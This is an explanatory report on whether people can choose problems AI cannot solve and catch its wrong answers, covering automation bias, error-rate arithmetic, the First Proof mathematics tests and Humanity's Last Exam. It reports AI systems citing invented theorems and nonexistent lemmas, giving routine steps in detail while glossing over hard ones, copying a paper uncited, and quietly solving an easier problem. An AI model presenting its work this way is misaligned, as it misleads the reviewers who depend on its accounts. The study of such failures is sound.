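# Can people still find problems AI cannot solve, and can they tell when its answers are wrong?

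## What is claimed about human judgement, and how it can be measured

People who work with artificial intelligence (AI) usually make two decisions themselves. In *problem selection*, they decide which problems to work on or give to an AI system, based on how much the problems matter or whether AI can solve them. In *output evaluation*, they decide whether an AI system's answer, proof, program or action is good enough to accept. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from vast collections of text and then write text, including mathematics and computer code. These models now do much of the work between the two decisions, but many researchers and commentators hold that human judgement remains essential for the decisions themselves.

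*Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI* (Turekian, Gabel and Martin, 2026) describes a student who uses generative AI to evaluate a vaccination strategy. The analysis is well organised and draws on evidence from around the world, but the plan would fail because it does not account for unreliable refrigeration, power cuts and low public trust where the vaccines are needed. Someone who knew the place would probably notice these problems. However, the example gives no figures for how often AI gives advice like this or how often readers notice, and whether human judgement is a real safeguard depends on both.

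### Three versions of the claim

People who defend human judgement may mean that people can currently find problems AI cannot solve and tell when its answers are wrong, that they will still be able to as AI improves, or that they should keep doing both whatever AI can do. These three claims need different evidence.

The part of the description about choosing problems has a fair amount of support. *pAI/MSc* (2026), which presents an AI system for research in machine learning theory, lists tasks that remain "stubbornly human", including judging whether a result is new and deciding what a paper is really about. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) surveys AI-assisted work in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, and reports that human researchers formulated or chose the main question in every case. This does not show that AI could not have done so. *IdeaTaste*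 (2026) comes closer to testing that. Its researchers gave AI agents the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with the papers that the same research community published in 2026. The agents fell well short, more in turning a direction into a concrete approach than in finding the directions that the community took. The comparison measures how closely the proposals resembled human choices, not whether those choices were good.

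The forecast has less support. *From Formulation to Articulation* explicitly does not make it. Su (2026), in *“Taste” Will Not Save You*, compares today's faith in human taste with the faith two years earlier in "prompt engineering", the craft of wording requests to a model. Commentators called prompt engineering a profession of the future until models stopped needing such careful wording. The failure of that prediction does not show that the forecast about taste is wrong, but researchers are already trying to train models to have taste. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses feedback from the research community to train models to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) argues that models can acquire such judgement from the records that scientific institutions leave.

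Turekian and colleagues worry that AI makes judgement more valuable but also disrupts how people acquire it. One reason, according to InfoQ's *Looks Good to Me* (2026), is that people need knowledge in their long-term memory to criticise an AI answer, and they don't build that knowledge when they hand a task to AI.

Two papers argue that some judgements should be left to people. In *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, Yang (2026) imagines an AI system that plans public services for several districts. Software has verified a proof that no permitted plan costs less, but residents of some districts object that they would wait far too long. The proof is sound. The residents are disputing the requirements that went into it, and Yang holds that people should decide those. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) similarly argue that an operator who defers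 to a machine in a high-stakes decision neglects a duty to exercise human judgement. No accuracy figure could overturn such a duty, but the duty is not evidence that people carry it out well. Requiring a human to approve every decision protects nobody if that person cannot recognise a bad one.

### Two senses of problem selection

Finding a problem that AI cannot solve is a different skill from deciding which problem is worth solving. It requires predicting what a model will fail at. Exam writers make this prediction when they look for questions that the best models will get wrong, and office workers make it when they choose which tasks to keep for themselves. Anyone can test the prediction by giving the problem to the model and comparing its response with the *ground truth*, the answer known to be right. The result goes out of date quickly, because the next model may solve the problem.

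The choice of which problems are worth solving can't be checked against a correct answer. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls this choice "categorically different from problem solving" because it requires weighing theoretical significance, practical tractability, the needs of a community and the resources available. The paper adds that AI can distort the choice even when people make it, because AI methods need a number to optimise and so draw researchers towards problems that provide one. Its example is the search for solid electrolytes, which are materials for a new kind of battery. The paper argues that before using AI, battery scientists should ask which bottleneck most limits the technology and whether any laboratory has the equipment to test the candidate materials.

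A person may be good at finding problems AI cannot solve but not at recognising which problems matter, since a puzzle that no model can solve may matter to nobody, and AI may easily solve a very important problem.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Much of the confidence in output evaluation rests on the observation that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates against the rules, while checking a completed grid takes a minute. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives another example: a website such as Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. If AI work were generally like this, people could supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

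Computer scientists have a formal version of the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. But NP is a poor guide to problems in general, because it includes only those whose solutions are easy to check. For other problems, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, for example, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

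Everyday answers can be hard to check for simpler reasons. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, as Wei notes, and checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it. If a long argument has one false step, a checker who doesn't know where it is, or whether there is one, has to follow the whole argument with equal care. A program such as Lean can do this mechanically for proofs written in a formal language. Advice can be even harder to check if its effects appear only years later. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Until the results are in, a checker can judge only whether the reasons sound right.

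In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike concedes that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but argues that they can much more easily decide whether a possible bug is real once a second model has pointed it out. His argument is less reassuring for errors that the second model also misses.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because training needs a quick and reliable signal of success. If this is right, AI will tend to stay weak at tasks where people find its mistakes hard to see. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about using AI agents for AI safety research, predicts a similar effect within a single task. It argues that training for human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are concentrated where reviewers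 are least likely to look.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

To measure how well a person checks AI answers, an experimenter needs a set of answers already known to be right or wrong. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong answers that the person marks as wrong, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of right answers that the person marks as wrong. Neither rate means much alone, because a person who rejects every answer has a catch rate of 100%. Accepting a wrong AI answer is called *overreliance*. Researchers also ask whether people and AI together do better than either does alone, which is called *complementarity*.

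Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong, and that the checker has a catch rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10%. There are 50 wrong answers. The checker catches 20 of them and lets 30 pass. Of the 950 right answers, the checker flags 95 and accepts 855. The accepted pile therefore holds 885 answers, and 30 of them, or 3.4%, are wrong. In general, if *p* is the share of wrong answers, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of errors among accepted answers is

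*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

When *c* equals *f*, this equals *p*, so flagging answers at random does not reduce the share of wrong answers among those accepted. The next case has the same checker but a better model, with only 1% of its answers wrong.

| Per 1,000 answers | 5% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the checker catches | 20 | 4 |
| Errors that pass | 30 | 6 |
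| Right answers the checker flags | 95 | 99 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| False alarms for each error caught | about 5 | about 25 |

With the better model, the person reads as many answers as before but catches a fifth as many errors. Each flag is also less likely to be right: about one in six points to a real error with the weaker model, and about one in 26 with the better one. Even ignoring the time spent reading, checking would do more good than harm only if a missed error did more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm with the weaker model, and about 25 times as much with the better one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar calculation for AI systems that check other AI systems' work. Giving such a system a detailed record of how the work was done cut its misses from 1.4% to zero but raised its false alarms from 39% to 60%. With equal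 numbers of right and wrong items, the record does more good than harm only if a miss does more than about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

The example optimistically assumes that the catch rate stays the same as the model improves. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), untrained people reviewed false matches made by commercial face recognition software. Their reviews reduced the errors, but at stricter security levels, where the software made fewer false matches, they caught a smaller share of those that remained. If the mistakes that are easiest to spot disappear first, a better model will make fewer errors, but people will be less likely to notice each one.

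### Calibration and the effort of checking

How hard a person checks depends on how often they expect to find an error. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how long a worker who wanted to save time overall would check each draft. Finding an error that is present takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes *R* minutes, and missing it wastes *c* minutes later (*c* no longer means the catch rate here). Under Lijo's assumptions, checking saves time only when the model's error rate is above κ/(*c* − *R*). With κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. The best checking time is then nearly nine minutes per draft if 5% of drafts contain an error, and less than one minute if 1% do.

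The worker has to know the AI's error rate, so *calibration* matters. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that turn out right. If a well-calibrated person is 90% sure of each of 100 answers, about 90 will be right. The same standard applies to a model's statements of confidence. In Lijo's model, a worker who believes the AI errs ten times less often than it does will let through ten times as many errors while appearing faster, if the true rate is well above the threshold. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.85%, somebody would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust on an AI reviewer, which is only indirect evidence about people. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. It let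 a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

### Automation bias

People can also follow a machine they do not especially trust. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even against other evidence, and researchers first studied it in aviation. The social psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues ran an early experiment with 80 undergraduates at a simple flight simulator. (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, wrongly describe them as flight crews.) Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

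According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, the aid gave no alert for six events it should have flagged. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these events on average, while students who had only the gauges missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Researchers call the first kind of mistake an omission error and the second a commission error.

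Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of 100 events against 83.68 without it, although the aid also caused some mistakes. They underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%, so excessive trust in the aid cannot fully explain those mistakes. Checking also took effort, and the aid was right most of the time.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all of the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though they said afterwards that such a warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when a person fails to consult contrary evidence within easy reach, and strong automation bias when the person knows of the evidence and follows the machine anyway. Which form the pilots showed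 depends on whether they had looked at the other indicators. A remedy for the weak form, such as putting the evidence on the same screen, may do nothing for the strong form.

### How often current models err

Error rates vary so much with the task that no single figure describes a model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, updated in October 2026, tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, but not refusals. The leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of the questions correctly at its highest setting and had a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% incorrectly.

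The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that a model presents as fact, and the rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is more than 50%, while two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have a rate of 4%, because they declined to answer nearly all the questions they did not get right. The rate matters as much as accuracy to a human checker, who has no error to catch when a model declines to answer. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The October update dropped questions that had become too easy, so these error rates come from deliberately hard questions and are probably higher than a user would see in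 ordinary work.

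## The First Proof tests of AI on unpublished research mathematics

First Proof is a project that tests AI systems on problems that research mathematicians have solved but not yet published. The solutions are not on the internet, so the systems cannot look them up, and the contributors can compare the systems' answers with their own proofs. The project ran three batches of ten problems each, in February, June and October 2026. Mathematicians chose the problems, partly by trying them on AI models, and other mathematicians refereed the answers in the June and October batches.

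### February: an open trial without grading

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) took the first ten *First Proof* problems from their own research, in fields from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. Most were lemmas, smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger theorem. The organisers chose problems with proofs of roughly five pages or less because they doubted that the AI systems of the time could handle anything longer. They published the problems with encrypted answers in early February and released the answers on 13 February. In the meantime, anyone could try any AI system on the problems. The organisers asked people to share their transcripts but did not grade the results.

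Before settling on the ten, they tried about twenty problems on models from Google and OpenAI to find the limit of what the models could solve. They could include a problem that the models solved, as long as no model had found an existing answer and a model could restate the problem correctly after reading a one-page description.

The contributors then judged the best answers that Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro gave to their problems. Joe Kileel found the answer to problem 9 essentially correct. Tamara Kolda thought the answer to problem 10 was better than her own because it needed less computation, though she traced its main idea to a paper that the model had not cited. On problem 5, the models stated the right result but sketched or garbled parts of the proof. Some runs cited lemmas that do not exist, and one attributed the result to an invented paper.

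Some of the wrong answers took expertise to recognize. Mohammed Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap in the answers to his geometry problem, number 8, because they made separate choices around each corner and edge of a surface without discussing whether the choices fitted together, but he still had to read carefully to find it. One answer assumed that the neighbourhoods of the edges could be kept apart from those of the corners, although every edge ends at a corner. On problem 6, by contrast, there was no false claim to catch, because ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote that it could not answer and offered a weaker result.

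OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and shared its attempts on 14 February. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five attempts that the company thought very likely to be correct, on problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. OpenAI had initially believed its answer to problem 2 was also correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Problem 2 requires a single function that works for every case of a certain kind. Paul Nelson, who contributed the problem, reported that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro sometimes built a different function for each case instead. That easier problem has a well-known solution, and the model's answers did not always mention the change. OpenAI's note does not describe the error in its own attempt.

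OpenAI staff helped the model with its five likely successes. They suggested that it retry promising strategies, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. Across all participants, AI systems solved at least six of the ten problems, according to Moskowitz in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. But the organisers found some answers nearly impossible to vet, and they often could not tell how much help the systems had received.

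### Choosing the June problems

For the second batch, the organisers ran all the tests themselves and recruited referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, asked mathematicians for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system outside the project's controlled tests. Each also wrote down in advance what was new in the proof and how hard the problem had been.

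From 23 to 30 April, the contributors tried their candidate problems on ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. They used a service that prevented the AI companies from keeping the questions, and limited each attempt to 30 minutes. The organisers wanted to be confident that a model could understand each problem, and that neither a standard method nor a similar proof in the literature would solve it. Gilbert, one of the contributors, says in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about twenty candidates and that a problem counted as "broken" if a model solved it or came close.

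The organisers discarded two problems at this stage. A model had immediately reduced one to a published result. For the other, a model found a reference from which the answer followed quickly, and the author asked to withdraw the problem. Gilbert also recalls a contributor whose problem a model could solve once he had phrased it suitably, so a model's failure could reflect the wording as well as the mathematics.

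None of the models solved any of the ten problems in the final selection. An independent expert checked each human proof, and the organisers balanced the selection by field, location and apparent difficulty. They put Gilbert's problem in a separate set for the public. The models had struggled with one step of it in April, but OpenAI announced so many results in combinatorics over the following weeks that she expected AI to solve that step soon.

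### What the June systems solved

The test began on 28 May, four weeks after the preliminary tests ended. One of the four systems was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt for each problem. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times, divide the work and check intermediate results. ProofCouncil, from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) relied mainly or entirely on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

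Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. The grading was double-blind, with animal names replacing the systems' names on the solutions. Two or three referees read each solution and gave it one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. The first two counted as a pass. In doubtful cases, a referee could call a mathematical gap minor only if a competent mathematician could be trusted to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

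Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list all the verdicts in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. ProofCouncil produced passing solutions to six problems, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to five each, and Momus to one. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's servers. Of the 39 solutions submitted, 17 passed.

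The preliminary tests were therefore a poor guide to which problems AI would fail to solve a month later. They left out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not available on the no-retention terms and later solved five of the problems from one prompt each. That model also had more time, and its nine logged answers averaged nearly 39 minutes each (5.8 hours in total), so the effect of a stronger model cannot be separated from that of a longer time limit.

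Momus solved problem 7 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had failed on it in April, so a harness and a longer run were enough without a stronger model. Only ProofCouncil solved problems 3 and 5, at a cost of $712 and $313. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's unsuccessful attempts at them cost $16 and $11. Gilbert notes that the June systems could also fetch some papers, while the April models made no web queries. The April failures therefore showed only that a few models, working alone and without the web, had not solved the problems in half an hour.

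The effort that the problems had cost people was not a reliable guide either.

| Problem | The contributors' account of its difficulty | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Several days | 3 |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Quick for a good student who knows a related proof, perhaps years otherwise | 3 |
| 3. Discrete probability | Needs a nice idea and wide knowledge | 1 |
| 4. Metric geometry | A third of one person's working time for two weeks | 0 |
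| 5. Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 |
| 6. Lattice theory | Four to five months, including work on a wider conjecture | 2 |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Three to four hours | 4 |
| 8. Matroids | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Not long, once one knows a trick | 3 |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Two to three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 |

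Every system solved the problem that had taken its authors an afternoon, but two systems also gave essentially flawless solutions to the one that had taken months. The contributors of problem 8 had estimated a 40–50% chance that an advanced AI system would complete the last and hardest step, but none did. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature, but were not necessarily harder (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

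Problem 2 fits that explanation. Richard Schwartz had adapted it from his own published theorem on paper Möbius bands, changing the setting so that an AI system could not apply the theorem directly. He wrote in advance that a system would have to find its own proof or recognise his paper, understand it and translate it to the new setting. He was right about what the task required, but three systems were able to translate the paper.

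By September, AI had proofs of the three remaining problems. Jiang and colleagues ran a harness called Ansatz with a newer OpenAI model and no web access. It solved every problem in the batch except number 3, on which it made partial progress. Another AI model, not a panel of referees, judged its answers, and the choice of judge can matter. In a variant of the system, the AI agents that proposed intermediate results also reviewed them, and they rejected only 3 of 831. A fresh AI verifier re-examined 206 of the results they had accepted and rejected 20.

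### An invented theorem and a false lemma

Larry Guth's problem 4 concerns maps from one four-dimensional box to another. The map covers the target box once, counting overlaps with a sign, and never increases the area of a surface. If the shortest side of the starting box is much shorter than that of the target, the starting box must make up for it in some other way. Let its sides be *R*₁ ≤ *R*₂ ≤ *R*₃ ≤ *R*₄, and let the target's be *S*₁ ≤ *S*₂ ≤ *S*₃ ≤ *S*₄. The task is to prove that, for some fixed constant *k*, at least one of these holds:

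*R*₃*R*₄ > *k* *S*₃*S*₄, or *R*₁*R*₂*R*₃*R*₄ > *k* *S*₁*S*₂*S*₃*S*₄ √(*S*₃/*S*₂).

Either the largest face of the starting box is at least a fixed fraction of the target's largest face, or its volume is at least a fixed fraction of the target's volume multiplied by √(*S*₃/*S*₂).

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution, which the organisers labelled 4C, quotes a theorem that is essentially the statement it was supposed to prove, so the required result follows trivially. It attributes the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, which contains nothing like it. All the referees noticed this. A reader who trusted the quotation could check the rest of the logic and find no mistake. But looking up Proposition 9.1 would reveal the invention even to someone with no idea how to solve the problem, so checking was much easier here than producing a proof.

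The mistake in solution 3B, the UCLA harness's answer to problem 3, took more work to expose. In the problem, a set of weights adds up to 1, and each weight has a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. The task is to find the values of *p* for which the weights whose coins land heads add up to at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights are. Simple examples rule out every value above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. With *p* = 0.4 and three equal weights, for instance, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads, which has a probability of 0.352. The difficult range is from 0 to 1/3.

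The UCLA solution handled the easy values correctly. Its argument for the difficult range relied on two lemmas that it presented as consequences of published work, but neither seems to appear in the works it cited. One of them, a comparison theorem, is false. Checking the citations could show only that the lemma lacked support, so the referees had to do some mathematics of their own to construct a counterexample. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution relied on a similar pair of unsupported lemmas, and the referees pointed out that a slightly weaker version of one of them is a known open conjecture.

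The human contributors had only a partial answer to problem 3. They proved the inequality for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a well-known conjecture. ProofCouncil did not find this connection, but it proved the inequality for *p* = 1/*k*, where *k* is any positive whole number, and for a further family of values that appears to be new. The referees accepted this as correct and novel, so one of the seven problems counted as solved is only partly solved.

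### Careful on the easy steps, vague on the hard ones

The two errors fit a pattern that the referees reported repeatedly. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the most difficult ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. The UCLA solution to problem 9 included an explanation that (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 8 was mostly lucid and covered easy material at length, but it gave the crucial step only one vague paragraph with irrelevant citations. A reader who spot-checks a proof like this will mostly see sound steps, and may take the detail as a sign that the whole proof is careful.

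The decisive error could also be small. On problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a real result but stated that a property held everywhere, when the result establishes it only *almost everywhere*, which in mathematics allows exceptions on a negligible set. Handling those exceptions was the whole difficulty of the problem. The organisers thought a non-expert would have trouble pinpointing the mistake.

Many of the correct solutions had serious citation failures. Some solutions to problem 2 followed Schwartz's paper almost line by line, including its labels for points and its private terminology, without citing it. The organisers wrote that they would have treated this as plagiarism in a human submission. Referees flagged missing or incorrect references in nine of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions, although it had been instructed to cite carefully. A missing reference also makes a correct proof harder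 to check, because the referee has to work out whether an unexplained step is a known result.

Abouzaid told Moskowitz that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Some correct solutions were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 depended on a "fact" that it attributed to the literature, but the referees established that the literature did not contain it. They spent a long time trying to decide whether it was true, and concluded that it probably was but that proving it would take substantial work.

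The referees nevertheless agreed closely on whether a solution should pass. In the list by Jiang and colleagues, they split on only one of the 39 submissions, the UCLA solution to problem 7. They agreed less on whether a passing solution contained a mistake. For each of the other three solutions to problem 7, at least one referee found it essentially flawless and another asked for a mathematical correction. The referees' agreement is also weaker evidence than if they had worked separately, because they met in person and could ask each other to clarify mathematical points.

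The batch does not measure how often expert referees catch wrong solutions, because the referees' own verdicts decided which solutions counted as wrong. The contributors' proofs showed which final answers were correct, and this exposed two Momus solutions that tried to prove false statements. But those proofs could not settle whether an unfamiliar argument for a true statement was valid. For example, ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5 took a different route from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless.

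### October: a penalty for wrong answers

The June grading did not reward systems for admitting failure. ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 4 made some progress and included a clear statement that the result was not proved, but it received the same verdict as the solution with the invented theorem. For the third batch, First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. Correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct, and an unanswered problem scored zero. If a solution would score 1 when right and −1 when wrong, submitting it raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

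Proofs could now be up to 12 pages long. Five systems each had 24 hours between 2 and 5 October. Thirty referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade the results.

| System | Built on | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Mainly GPT-6 Astra, with models from Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Used directly, without a harness | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
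| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, ignoring faults in citation and exposition. Most of the failures came from particular systems. Humanize used an *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download and run, and all its solutions contained major errors. MerLean, a harness built on GPT-6 Astra, solved fewer problems than that model did from a single prompt, so a harness does not guarantee better results.

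Siege, the harness that Anthropic provided, declined to answer problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10. Three of the five answers it submitted were correct, which left a user with two faulty answers to catch. GPT-6 Astra left three, but it solved more than twice as many problems. Whether Siege was right to decline the other five problems depends on how good its answers would have been, and no referee saw any, so the figures are not good evidence that Siege can recognise its own failures.

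Citations had improved. Referees judged them adequate in 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and in 7 of ProofCouncil's. The writing was still weak, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, down from about $3,200 in June, and the direct test of OpenAI's model cost $36, down from $117. First Proof reports that each system solved two more problems than in June. Based on the June verdicts, ProofCouncil solved three more, or two more if it is also credited in June with problem 6, which it lost to the server errors.

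It is unclear whether any AI model had tried and failed to solve the October problems before the test. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes how mathematicians submitted problems, how referees checked every submission and how the organisers selected ten, but it doesn't mention trying the problems on AI beforehand. The nine correct answers therefore don't show that people had wrongly predicted AI would fail on those problems.

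### Ten short problems at a time

With only ten problems in a batch, chance has a large effect on the scores. If the October problems were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be about 35% to 93% for a system with seven correct answers, and about 56% to nearly 100% for one with nine. Luck could easily explain ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra, but could not easily explain the gap between either of them and Humanize. Comparisons between batches are even less certain because the problems, the maximum proof length and the scoring changed along with the models.

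The problems are also unusual because each must already have a human proof that is only a few pages long. According to Castelvecchi's headline, humans outperformed AI in June, but the human score was ten out of ten because the test included only problems that people had already solved. Nobody gave a second group of mathematicians 24 hours to solve the same problems. The limit on length also excludes long arguments, where an error might be hardest to find. The tests begin after somebody has decided what to prove, and the organisers say they do not yet know how to measure whether AI can pose interesting conjectures.

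Within these limits, the June and October batches supply information that most announcements of AI proofs lack. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that successes are announced, often with no record of the cost or of human help, while failures are not. First Proof published the failures, costs and logs, and allowed no human help during the runs. Adamczewski and Bloom applied similar controls to 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. They gave each system a budget of $300 per problem and required a proof that the proof checker Lean could verify. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, or about two, and four other systems solved none. Later results on open problems have surpassed that score. But GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten October problems, all of which were known to have short proofs, which shows how much success depended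 on the choice of problems.

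## Exam questions and puzzles written to defeat AI

First Proof tried about twenty candidate problems on AI models before choosing its June set. Exam writers have also screened questions this way, but on a far larger scale and with a stricter rule that excludes any question the leading models can answer. They adopted the rule because the best models were getting nearly full marks on older *benchmarks*, the standard tests for comparing AI systems.

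### How Humanity's Last Exam gathered its questions

The best-known exam of this kind is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the company Scale AI. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, most of them academics. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Every question needed one definite answer that a program could mark and that a quick web search would not find. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

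When a contributor submitted a draft question, software tested it on several leading models of late 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

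Specialists with graduate degrees then reviewed these questions and suggested improvements. In a second round, the organisers and a smaller group of reviewers decided which to accept. Reviewers did not have to check an author's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes, so a difficult question could enter the exam even if only its author had worked out the answer.

The first published scores, in January 2025, ranged from 3.3% for GPT-4o to 9.4% for DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The scores were low partly because GPT-4o was one of the models used to screen questions for the exam, and nearly all the questions included were ones it had already failed. DeepSeek-R1 was not used in the screening.

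Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. Models working without tools such as web search took only a few months longer. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 56.8% and its successor, Mythos 5, at 59.0%. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, according to Anthropic figures reproduced by the software company Vellum.

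Independent tests give slightly lower numbers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 scored 53% when Artificial Analysis tested it, and refused to answer 9% of the questions. It was right on about 58% of those it answered, close to the 57.8% that Anthropic published.

### Errors in the answer key

Some of the official answers are wrong. Phan and colleagues themselves estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of them, and with about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health.

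FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, found a higher error rate in July 2025. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), it used an AI agent to search the scientific literature for evidence on the official answers to the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images, and had independent experts examine the questions too. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. Whether the other 20% were correct depended on how one read the question or the evidence. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

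In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in the exam. Outside experts judged each question, its official answer and the author's explanation. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, to show where their answers differed from the official one, and another group of experts made the final decision. They passed only 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams then proposed repairs to the questions that seemed fixable, which produced 1,143 corrected questions. The experts could not settle the remaining 689.

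Many of the repaired questions had a correct answer and only a faulty explanation, which does not affect a model's score, so well under three-quarters of the exam was wrong. After the repairs, models gained roughly 8 to 12 percentage points across all the questions without images, and 30 to 40 points on those where the experts had changed the wording or the official answer. These gains imply that about a quarter of the questions needed such a change.

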